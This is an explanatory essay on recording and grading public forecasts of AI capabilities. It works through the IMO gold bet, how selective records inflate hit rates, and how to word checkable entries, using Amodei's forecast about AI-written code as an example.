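# Keeping a public ledger of AI capability forecasts, and scoring its hits, misses and contested results

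## What a prediction ledger records

A prediction ledger is a public record of dated forecasts in which every entry stays on view and someone later grades it against what happened. Ledgers of AI forecasts hold claims about what AI systems will do and what will follow from it, such as the score a model will reach on some test by December, the year software will write most of a company's code, or the revenue of the leading developer. People keep them to find out how far to trust the next forecast from the same person or method.

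### One forecast from statement to grade

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, argued about how soon a machine could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which pre-university students work on six very hard problems. They put the disagreement on record a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any of the years 2022 to 2025. He recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%, and after an exchange of emails treated it as exactly 16%. He also wrote down beforehand that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if an AI got gold, and that he himself would get an eighth of a bit if none did.

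On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold level. Two days later Google DeepMind announced a result for a version of its Gemini model. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that it solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 out of 42 points within the contest's time limit. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, so Yudkowsky won the bit at stake.

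### The parts of an entry

The claim is the statement that can turn out true or false, and small changes to it can change the result. Besides his forecast on the gold medal, Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem, which under his rule would usually be problem six. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that both companies' systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. The results that week in July therefore went against Christiano's gold medal forecast but did not support the claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

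The probability is the forecaster's stated degree of belief. The IMO bet makes no sense without it, because both men thought gold was unlikely and differed only on how unlikely. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, lists the claim as a "Hit" for Yudkowsky, although he thought it about five times likelier to fail than to come true. He was right to be less confident of failure than Christiano was. If the question is when something will happen, the forecaster spreads the probability over possible dates. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked about the same contest in this form, and *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes its rules.

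The deadline is the date by which the event must happen for the claim to count as true. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano had spoken of a system built before that July's contest. If a company had tried the July problems in November and succeeded, each could have claimed to be right. Christiano noticed this before the contest and wrote that he would have given about 10% to the looser, end-of-year version.

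He did so in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the page for this question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Most of the comment consists of resolution criteria, the written rules for which evidence settles an entry and how. An answer had to be fully correct to earn any credit. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Its developers had to choose their software and settings before they saw the problems, and they could not run a hundred attempts and report only the one that reached gold. A company could grade its own answers if he found the grading defensible.

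Other people wrote different rules for what sounds like the same event. The market listed in *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* based its answer on two prize bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, and "yes" was priced at a tenth of a cent in the listed trades. Yudkowsky had complained years earlier that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open-sourced before the first day of the contest, a condition that a system could fail even if it could do the mathematics.

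The resolution is someone's decision, under the criteria, about what happened. The Manifold market would resolve to yes if either of the two men acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The evidence was good but incomplete. IMO coordinators had marked DeepMind's answers by the standard they use for students, but Luong and Lockhart note that the coordinators did not review the system or the process behind it. The two men therefore had only the company's word on whether anyone had adjusted the model after seeing the problems. Christiano had foreseen this too, and had promised to give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest.

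The last item is the score, a number that compares the probability with the outcome. In the IMO bet, Yudkowsky earned one bit because he gave the outcome a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. A score does not determine how much trust in a forecaster should change. Christiano first suggested that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He also wished for "a bigger portfolio of bets", which a ledger roughly provides.

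### Calibration and baselines

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so judging it requires enough of them. Christiano gave an 8% chance to an event that then happened. This doesn't prove the forecast was faulty, because even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about one in twelve events given an 8% chance will happen.

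A baseline is a simple rival forecast, such as a past frequency, a trend line or a market price, that shows whether the forecaster added anything. Predicting sun in a desert, for example, takes no skill. The Manifold price is an obvious baseline for the IMO bet, and it is fairer to use the price from early 2022, when one trader reported pushing it down from 58% to 40%, than one from 2025. The price stood at 45% at one point in 2025, before the question resolved, but by then everyone knew that DeepMind's systems had reached silver standard in 2024, which nobody could have known when the bet was made public. Even 40% was far above the probability either man gave to gold, though it is weak evidence because it came from a handful of play-money bets in a new market. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, from a forecasting company with a commercial interest in the matter,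 says that human and AI forecasters in a contest should face "the same questions, at the same time, under the same rules", and the same condition applies to baselines.

### What a ledger adds to memory and punditry

When nobody writes a forecast down, people can easily improve it afterwards. They remember having expected what happened, or remember the general drift of what they said and fit it to events. A dated entry prevents this. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which considers the AI 2027 scenario far too fast, describes looking forward to gloating in December 2027, then realising that it would not count without first registering the predictions publicly.

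A ledger also records how many claims a forecaster made, which readers need to work out a success rate. Praise for a forecaster usually lists only the successes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* looks back on a 2021 essay in which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. Its verdict is "He got it all right", followed at once by exceptions: the US limited chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had predicted. The essay may well deserve the praise, but a reader cannot tell whether these exceptions came from ten claims or a hundred, or what would have counted as an exception.

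Published expert opinion often lacks the details needed to establish a denominator for a hit rate. *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, from LabDerIA, a Mexican university laboratory, describes an attempt to check 65 expert predictions about AI and law that The National Law Review published in December 2024. The predictions contained 141 separate claims. None had a probability, a concrete deadline or a criterion fixed in advance, and many were so vague that they could hardly fail. The laboratory compares this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to find a horoscope accurate because its sentences fit nearly everyone.

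### Four kinds of record

Existing records of AI forecasts differ mainly in who makes the forecasts and who grades them.

In some ledgers, the same group makes the predictions and scores them. Each autumn the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks each as a hit, a partial or a miss. State of AI Report (2026) counts 78 predictions since 2018. Its rules are that nobody edits the original wording and that every verdict comes with a one-line reason, which readers can dispute if they find the scoring too generous. The entries have a claim and a deadline but no probability. A typical one from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents.

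A scenario is a more unusual thing to grade. AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of AI companies automating their own research. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working a future out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which have value even when each is unlikely. The whole story is therefore not expected to come true, and a right-or-wrong verdict on it would be worthless. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimates how fast events are moving compared with the story. The group behind the scenario wrote this assessment, so the forecasters are again grading themselves. They take the numerical predictions one by one, comment on the rest passage by passage, and then shift their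 expectations to be faster or slower.

A third party can also collect what other people have said. The 15 August 2026 issue of AI Forecast Ledger had twelve such claims, each with a grading rule, dated evidence and a check by two AI models. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which continues a yearly series on the forum LessWrong, gathers what she calls a "convenience sample" of predictions and judges those that have come due. The advantage is that forecasters no longer grade themselves. The drawback is that most of the people quoted never wrote an entry, so the collector has to supply the missing parts, often after the event. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger grades this claim by whether demand for radiologists, or their number, fell. That tests the advice he drew from the forecast,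 to stop training radiologists, more than the forecast itself, because a system could outperform radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them.

In surveys and on forecasting platforms, an organiser writes the questions and criteria, many people answer with numbers, and the organiser or the platform resolves the questions. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the group AI Digest in which 421 people forecast outcomes such as the best score on named tests by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts questions such as what share of American electricity AI will use in 2030. Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone and lets them change their numbers until a question closes. These records hold probabilities, so they are the ones that might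 allow a study of calibration.

| Kind of record | Example | Who forecasts | Who grades | Usual form of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-graded annual predictions | State of AI Report | The report's authors | The same authors, a year later | Claim with a one-year deadline |
| Graded scenario | AI 2027 | The scenario's authors | The same authors | Numbers and passages in a dated story |
| Third party's list | AI Forecast Ledger; Taylor | Public figures and others | The collector | Quotation, with a rule or judgement added |
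| Survey or platform | AI Digest; Forecasting Research Institute; Metaculus | Respondents or site users | The organiser or platform | Question with criteria and a numerical forecast |

### Why AI capabilities are hard to record

The benchmarks that matter when a forecast is graded may not have existed when it was made. Benchmarks are the standard sets of problems on which developers compare models. When AI Futures Project graded its scenario in early 2026, it listed the benchmarks it now considered most important. It had registered predictions on only one of them, a measure of how long a coding task a model can complete. The others had not existed when it wrote the scenario less than a year before. A model's score can also pass a forecast while responses are still being collected. Halfway through the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced its model o3. The organisers' estimate of o3's score on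 FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, a year later.

Even the baseline score given to forecasters can be wrong. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 35%, but later learned that a US government institute had measured 45% for another model.

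Vague terms also make forecasts hard to score. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed test, and Taylor's collection contains several conflicting ones. One programmer defines it as an algorithm that can prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as well as he can, while another forecaster requires AI that can do all jobs. A system might meet the first definition years before the second. One of the nine open predictions in the State of AI Report reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Taylor concludes that the term is becoming less useful and that forecasters need to say what observation would settle their claim.

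Developers hold much of the evidence, because they run many of the tests themselves, under conditions they choose. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the score, because it was the best of five attempts and their rules allowed one. OpenAI also said that its model worked under the contestants' rules at the IMO, without tools or internet, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Unlike DeepMind's entry, OpenAI's was not officially graded. Sometimes the developer also controls the scale used to resolve a forecast. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk for its models in four categories by the end of 2025. In April OpenAI replaced the framework that defined the categories. Two of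 the questions had already resolved to yes, but the organisers said that the other two would have to resolve as ambiguous.

A forecast can resolve clearly and still leave people unsure what they have learned. In 2022 Christiano expected that an IMO gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. When AI reached gold, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that earlier results had already made most of this potential visible. It noted that a publicly available Gemini model, given four tries at each problem, had already solved one of medium difficulty and come close on others. Both judgements can be reasonable, since three years of other evidence came between them. Forecasters may also disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that one person can expect advanced AI to come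 late because scores will rise slowly, and another because high scores will mean little. The two would record different benchmark forecasts in a ledger, and the results would test the first person's reasons but hardly test the second's.

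## Which forecasts are recorded, and how selective records mislead

The choice of which forecasts go into a ledger can change the results as much as the forecaster's skill does. The obvious mistake is to pick forecasts because they came true, as forecasters do when they advertise their successes. Some collectors make the opposite mistake and pick the claims most likely to fail.

### How dropping misses raises a hit rate

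Suppose a forecaster makes 40 forecasts, of which 20 come true and 20 fail. In a short biography for a book jacket, the forecaster later lists all 20 successes but only 8 of the failures, perhaps because the other 12 are embarrassing or forgotten. Every entry is accurate, but a reader who counts 20 successes among 28 forecasts will conclude that the forecaster is right 71% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

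In general, if h is the true hit rate (the share of settled forecasts that came true) and d is the share of misses left out, then:

displayed hit rate = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − d))

With h = 0.5 and d = 0.6 this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. Other values look like this:

| True hit rate | Displayed, no misses dropped | Displayed, 60% of misses dropped | Displayed, 90% of misses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
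| 30% | 30% | 52% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 96% |

When nine in ten misses are left out of the record, a forecaster who is usually wrong looks much like one who is usually right. Readers can't work out the true hit rate from the displayed rate unless they know d. A forecaster who is right 30% of the time and drops 83% of the misses also shows a hit rate of 71%.

A page of successful forecasts does little harm if it also gives the full count of hits and misses. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven predictions, one of which the report had graded only partly correct. The same page gives the totals for all 69 graded predictions, a third of which were misses, and directs readers to the complete list.

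Lenient grading can inflate an accuracy rate, just as selective records can. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions, a figure that includes twelve predictions marked correct although they were off by a year or two. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu regraded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, as it stood at the time, and got 7%. Dropped misses can't explain the gap, because both men graded the same list. A complete list protects readers only against selection, so they also need to see the individual grades.

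### The winners of a large field

Selection can happen even when every forecaster keeps a complete and honest record. Suppose 1,000 people each answer eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all eight right is one in 256, so about four people will have a perfect record, and about 31 more will miss only one question. A journalist who wants to interview someone with a good record will find one of these people.

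A perfect record is still evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are skilled and get each question right 90% of the time. About four of those ten will get all eight right, and so will about four of the 990 coin-tossers. Someone picked from those with perfect records is then about as likely to be lucky as skilled, and has roughly a 70% chance of getting the next question right. A reader can't do this calculation without knowing how many people were in the field, which profiles of successful forecasters rarely mention.

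For example, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a developer at a forecasting startup who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet real money on events. He may be very good, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a large enough crowd of gamblers will include a few spectacular winners even if none of them has skill. His firm's system did not finish in the top five in the contest the article covered.

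The economist Tyler Cowen has raised the same worry about famous thinkers. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) quotes him asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warning against selecting "those who are famous because they got some big things right".

People nevertheless use single successes as credentials. When Astral Codex Ten introduced the team behind AI 2027, it described one member's investment firm as having done a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting", because the firm had invested early in Anthropic. The post doesn't mention how the firm's other investments did. Eli Lifland's credential, first place in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, is better because a ranking at least implies competitors and a scoring rule. The post also says that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay benefited from luck, and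 does not expect as much luck again. Luu found less caution among the futurists he studied. The poor predictors often promoted new forecasts by citing a few earlier ones that had come true, or that vaguely resembled something true.

### Padding, splitting, waiting and rewording

Forecasters can raise their hit rate without hiding any misses by adding easy claims. A forecaster with four hits in ten can add ten claims that nobody doubts and report 14 hits in 20, which raises the rate from 40% to 70%. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky reviewed Heinlein's record and thought many of the correct predictions were either very obvious or hard to interpret.

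Expert forecasts about AI and law can also score well by including safe predictions. In *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S*, the Mexican laboratory LabDerIA graded all 141 claims it had extracted from The National Law Review and marked 78 correct, 42 partial and 21 incorrect. Claims about regulation did best, partly because the experts had correctly expected Congress to do nothing. LabDerIA weights its scores by how specific a claim is, but a claim such as "Congress will pass no AI law this year" is specific and still usually safe.

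Grading difficulty separately works better. Arb Research, a consultancy that scored old predictions by Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, used a five-point scale. Level 1 was for claims already generally known, level 2 for expert consensus, level 3 for speculation that followed a trend, level 4 for claims that went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed, and level 5 for claims with no trend behind them. Readers can then look at only the harder predictions. But graders rate difficulty after they know the outcome, when a correct prediction may look more obvious than it was. Karnofsky reports that one prediction dropped out of his hardest group when its rating fell to 3, a change he disagreed with.

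The number of forecasts in a text also depends on who counts them. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, asked language models to extract the predictions from a single newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found from 6 to 17 on different runs with the same settings. Its successor o1 found 12 to 17, and Arb's human readers had found 14. A compiler could exploit this freedom to improve a record. If five ideas are right and five are wrong, writing each right idea as three entries and each wrong idea as one raises the hit rate from 50% to 75%.

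A rule about duplicates helps a little. Unmitigated Wisdom's *Prediction Ledger*, which grades forecasts from a Telegram channel, merges two predictions only if one literally restates the other with a different date, so repeating a forecast five times can't earn five hits. But one idea can still earn several hits, because each of its observable consequences has its own entry. Merging also loses information when a forecaster postpones a failed forecast. If the forecast fails by Friday but comes true by the new deadline a week later, the ledger has one verdict where a strict record would have a miss and a hit.

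Moving a forecast's date can keep a miss out of the count for decades. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, Luu notes, he was giving 2029 as the date, 18 years later than his original deadline. A record that replaced the old date with the new one would contain one open forecast and omit the miss.

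A ledger can legitimately list forecasts as open before their deadlines, but should leave them out of its hit rate. The record becomes misleading when a deadline passes and nobody changes the label, or when a compiler awards credit early. The eleven successes on State of AI Report's page include a forecast that opposition to data centres would spread across the US and sway certain elections in 2026. The report graded it partial in October because the November results were not yet in. Since a partial earns half credit in one of the report's two totals, leaving the entry open for a few more weeks would have been cleaner. Old entries can also disappear from a record. World Monitor, a site that publishes geopolitical forecasts with a scorecard, keeps only a rolling window of them, so it drops old misses along with old hits. It warns users not to rely on the scorecard at all while the record is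 under audit.

Admirers can most easily reword a forecast after the event. Some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin. Luu checked the interview and found that Fuller had described an accounting system in which wealth is energy and can only grow, because energy is never lost. Bitcoin uses energy but otherwise has almost nothing in common with this system.

Updated forecasts can mislead too, even when the updates are honest. The personal ledger *Predictions* has five resolved forecasts, four of them right, and publishes two Brier scores for them. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.25. The ledger's score is 0.263 for the forecasts as first signed and 0.158 as later updated. Forecasters should update on news, but a reader who saw only the updated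 score would think this one did clearly better than always saying 50%, when the original forecasts did slightly worse. The count of four right out of five also hides this.

### Collecting the claims most likely to fail

A selective record can also make forecasters look less accurate than they are. AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be bold ones with early dates, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Such predictions would fail more often than ordinary forecasts even if the collector chose them without knowing how they turned out.

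In mid-August 2026 the ledger had twelve entries, of which five had settled, one of them as a hit. On 4 September it had eleven entries, still with five settled and one hit. The site reports this as a 20% hit rate. With so few settled forecasts, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate runs from about 4% to 62%. Even that wide range assumes that the five were a random sample from a larger group of forecasts, which they were not.

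The deadlines skew the count further. All five settled claims had target dates of 2021 or 2025, while the open ones run from 2027 into the 2030s. One open claim is AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade off. It can't count as a hit until most of that decade has passed, whereas a claim that human-level AI would arrive in 2025 had failed by the end of that year. Until advanced AI arrives, forecasters who expected it soonest will be scored before those who expected it later. If it arrives early, the cautious forecasts will start to fail, and the record could change quickly.

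The ledger also includes some claims that were chosen after their outcomes were known. Its history shows that the entry for Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was created on 24 June 2026, five years after the target date and long after the forecast had become a standing joke about AI hype. A correct radiology forecast from 2016 would have been less likely to attract attention.

Jessica Taylor's yearly list on LessWrong has a similar tilt, but she says so herself. In the 2025 edition, she evaluates twelve predictions about that year and finds one correct, one partially correct and ten false or probably false. She concludes that they mostly overestimated AI, and adds that people who make notable predictions about the near term are more likely to expect impressive results. Her preference for specific, near-term claims, which she can evaluate sooner, probably strengthens the effect.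 The one correct prediction came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus, who had said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks. One of the misses was Taylor's own underestimate of how well language models would handle a word puzzle.

Both collections are good evidence about the individual claims in them. For example, a reader can look up what happened after a famous executive predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. The collections also give some reason to be suspicious of confident public claims about dramatic change within a year. They cannot show how often AI forecasts come true, or whether forecasters as a group expect too much, because cautious and little-publicized forecasts were less likely to be included. Comparing the two collections adds little because they share some misses, including Musk's claim and the one about code.

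### Testing the remedies

A written inclusion rule helps only if it doesn't depend on whether a prediction came true. Boys Who Cried AI's *Methodology & scope* sets out clear conditions for an archive of predictions about the arrival of human-level AI and severe effects on society. The predictor must have had a role in AI, the prediction must name a year or short window, and the quotation must have a good source. But if the date has passed, the rule describes the case as one where "the predictor has been publicly falsified or has retracted". This doesn't clearly cover predictions that came true before the archive existed. The gap matters little for predictions of human-level AI by some past year, but predictions about jobs could easily have come true. Leaving out hits biases a record in the opposite direction from leaving out misses. If half of all predictions came true but 60% of those hits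 were left out, the record would show a hit rate of 29%.

A strict enough rule can also keep out padding. LabDerIA is developing a ranking in which two evaluators check each new prediction on five points, including whether an informed observer would see real uncertainty in it. A prediction needs a score of at least three to be included. A precise, dated and verifiable claim that everyone already believes scores four, so it qualifies. Making the uncertainty check compulsory would exclude such claims, but it would also lead to more arguments about what everyone already believes.

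Logging forecasts before the outcome is known removes the main opportunity to select the hits, because nobody yet knows which forecasts will be right. In this respect, the open entries in AI Forecast Ledger will eventually be better evidence than the settled ones, although the preference for attention-getting claims will still affect which forecasts are recorded. Early logging doesn't stop people from padding the record with easy forecasts, and it still misses anyone who never enters one.

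A collector can go back over everything such people said. A reader of Taylor's list proposed software that would gather all the empirical predictions made by about a hundred prominent AI commentators and grade them automatically. Arb did something close to this by hand. It assembled 475 files of Asimov's, Clarke's and Heinlein's nonfiction, about a third of what they had written, searched them for predictions and hired contractors to help score the hundreds it found. It left out the fiction, which the writers are famous for. It published the full data and offered critics $5 for each cell they got it to correct.

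Asimov was right about half the time on predictions that Karnofsky considered detailed and far from obvious. Clarke had a similar rate with less impressive hits, and Heinlein was nearer 35%. These rates are more informative than most futurists' records because nobody chose the predictions for having succeeded or failed. However, Arb could use only the texts it found in digital form, and books that have aged well may be easier to find. The writers also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they knew which of their predictions were less likely to come true.

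The work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts, which is a lot for a volunteer who wants to check a pundit's record. Spicer tried to automate the rest. On the Asimov article, the software matched ten predictions with Arb's and gave seven of them the same score. That is promising for a first attempt with models now well behind the best, but one short article with fairly explicit predictions is an easy test.

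Having an outsider choose the forecasts keeps the forecaster's own interest in the result from influencing the selection. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* covers at least 400 forecasts from 17 documents containing long-range forecasts by governments, industry bodies and analysis firms. The foundation Open Philanthropy picked the documents, and a separate company extracted and analysed the forecasts. Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. All of them had poor records, so he added several successful forecasters from memory for comparison and warned that this could introduce biases of its own. His comparison between good and bad methods therefore sets futurists from an independent list against forecasters he chose because he already thought they were good.

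Outsiders have interests too. Karnofsky, who commissioned Arb's study, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer people who dismiss all long-range forecasting. He says he picked the three writers by searching online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, and that he did not run similar searches on other people and discard them. Readers have to take his word for this, which they wouldn't need to do if he had announced the names before looking at any predictions.

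The easiest remedy is to publish a total that counts every entry ever logged as a hit, partial, miss, open entry, annulled entry (one removed from scoring because nobody can apply its criteria) or withdrawal. When AI Forecast Ledger's total changed between August and September, a pending entry called "Agents earn revenue" disappeared from the record. There may have been a good reason to remove it, but the scorecard has lines only for hits, misses and open forecasts, so a reader who first arrived in September would not know that the entry had existed.

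If a ledger reports how many entries were removed, readers can work out how much the removals could affect its hit rate. Suppose a ledger shows 12 hits and 4 misses, a rate of 75%, and reports 4 removed entries. If all four would have missed, the rate would be 60%, and if all four would have hit, it would be 80%. A narrow range means the removals make little difference, whatever the motive for them, but if the range is wide, the ledger's keeper should give readers a reason for each one.

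### Bold forecasts

Recording every miss can discourage ambitious forecasts, which are often the most useful ones, if forecasters are judged by hit rate alone. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a hit rate of 100%, which he attributes mostly to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of other people's bad bets. He gives the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, but judges Yegge's general vision of the future to be quite accurate. A ranking by hit rate would put Caplan far ahead and encourage other forecasters to make only safe predictions.

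The remedy is to keep the misses and change how forecasts are scored. A forecaster who attaches a probability can make a bold claim at 15% and lose little when it fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky gained credit in the olympiad bet with a forecast of 16%, because the other side had said 8%. Where a record has no probabilities, difficulty grades like Arb's can separate hits on hard predictions from hits on easy ones. Public misses don't always make forecasters timid. State of AI Report has publicly graded its predictions for years and now has 23 misses, yet it still forecast that opposition to data centres would sway elections in 2026. That is a single case, and an annual report benefits from the attention that a bold prediction brings. An executive or a civil servant might well avoid making dated predictions.

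Hiding the misses would encourage a less useful kind of boldness. Someone who makes twenty unrelated claims, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right and could then publicize only the successes.

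## Writing an entry that can be checked later

A complete list of forecasts is of little use if people can't agree on which ones came true. Many disagreements begin with the forecast's wording. A forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, shows how much a single sentence can leave unspecified.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, where the chair asked him how AI would affect jobs. In the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he answers that programming is not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and adds, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He says AI might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months, but that programmers would still have to decide what an app was for, make the overall design choices and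 judge whether the design was secure.

Journalists soon changed the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that week that AI would be writing 90% "of all the code produced", though he had not said whose code he meant. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) had changed the window to six to nine months and the share to "up to 90%". A grader who trusted that version would have waited until December 2025 and could have counted a share of 30% as a success. The date of the talk is also uncertain. A Business Insider report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) puts it on a Monday, which would be 10 March, while The Singju Post (2025) dates its transcript 11 March.

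Amodei's exact words still leave four things open:

- Whose code he meant. It could be all the code in the world, the code of professional software companies, or Anthropic's own. "What we are finding", he said just before the forecast, which may point to Anthropic, but the question was about jobs in general.
- What counts as code. It could be every line a model produces, only the lines that engineers merge (add to a shared code base that colleagues use), or code weighted by its value.
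- How much people may help. He expected programmers to specify the design, but he did not say whether a line still counts if a programmer corrects it, or if a model only completed what the programmer had begun to type.
- How sure he was. "I think" could mean 55% or 95%.

Both ledgers that graded the forecast marked it wrong. Taylor took the six months to end in September 2025 and judged the claim "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric. Someone who thinks lines are the natural measure of code could accept all her evidence and still dispute the grade. AI Forecast Ledger shortens the claim to "AI writes 90% of code", gives it a target year of 2025 and marks it "Missed". Using the whole year did not change the grade here, but if AI had reached 90% in November, the forecast would have been marked correct despite coming true two months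 late.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested Amodei's forecast on what it considered the charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the talk, it estimated from public statements and conversations with employees that AI was writing about half of the lines merged at Anthropic. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all code that was of any use, such as scripts run once and thrown away. Whether the forecast was far off or nearly right therefore depends on which code is counted.

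That autumn Amodei told the businessman Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, whether the forecast had come true, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These estimates are a chatbot's summary of industry surveys and deserve little weight, but they show how much the choice of measure matters.

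### A late arrival is still a miss

The reported shares kept rising after the deadline. In another January article, Fortune (2026) reported a company-wide figure from an Anthropic spokesperson and a much higher one from the engineer Boris Cherny, who said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave a figure for merged code. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, a news item on a software tools site, cites two self-reported shares for other companies.

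| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Google | About 25% | AI Productivity |
| Mid-2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | AI Productivity |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" (Amodei) | Redwood Research |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic, merged lines | About 50% (estimate) | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70% to 90% | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | 20% to 40% | Fortune |
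| May 2026 | Anthropic, merged code | More than 80% | Anthropic |

Google's figure predates the talk, so it shows only where one large company started. Anthropic's "more than 80%" may or may not mean 90%, and it dates from May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei spoke. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, saved the forecast in March 2025 expecting to laugh at it a year later, but instead concluded that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". That is a fair comment on his general outlook, since the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, but the deadline in the entry was six months. A ledger should record the miss along with the date the share reached the predicted level, because almost any forecast about a rising quantity becomes a hit if the grader waits long enough.

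Even a clearly worded entry about lines of code would reveal little about productivity. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, each worth 5% as much as a human line, AI writes 90% of the code but the value of the output rises by only 45%. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggests 5% to 20% as a possible value for low-stakes code that nobody would have written without AI. It also notes that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. Someone who cares about productivity should therefore forecast productivity, even though it is harder to measure.

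### The fields of an entry

Most capability forecasts need the fields below. The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts.

| Field | What to write down | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation and source | The exact words, speaker and date, with an archived copy | A paraphrase changes the number or the deadline |
| Probability | A percentage | "I think" becomes near-certainty after a hit and a guess after a miss |
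| Deadline | Day, hour and time zone, and whether the event or its announcement must come first | A result on the last evening counts in California but not in London |
| Benchmark version and data split | The edition of the test and the exact set of problems | A developer reports a score on an easier or smaller set |
| Harness | Permitted tools and number of attempts | One model has two scores, and each side cites the one it likes |
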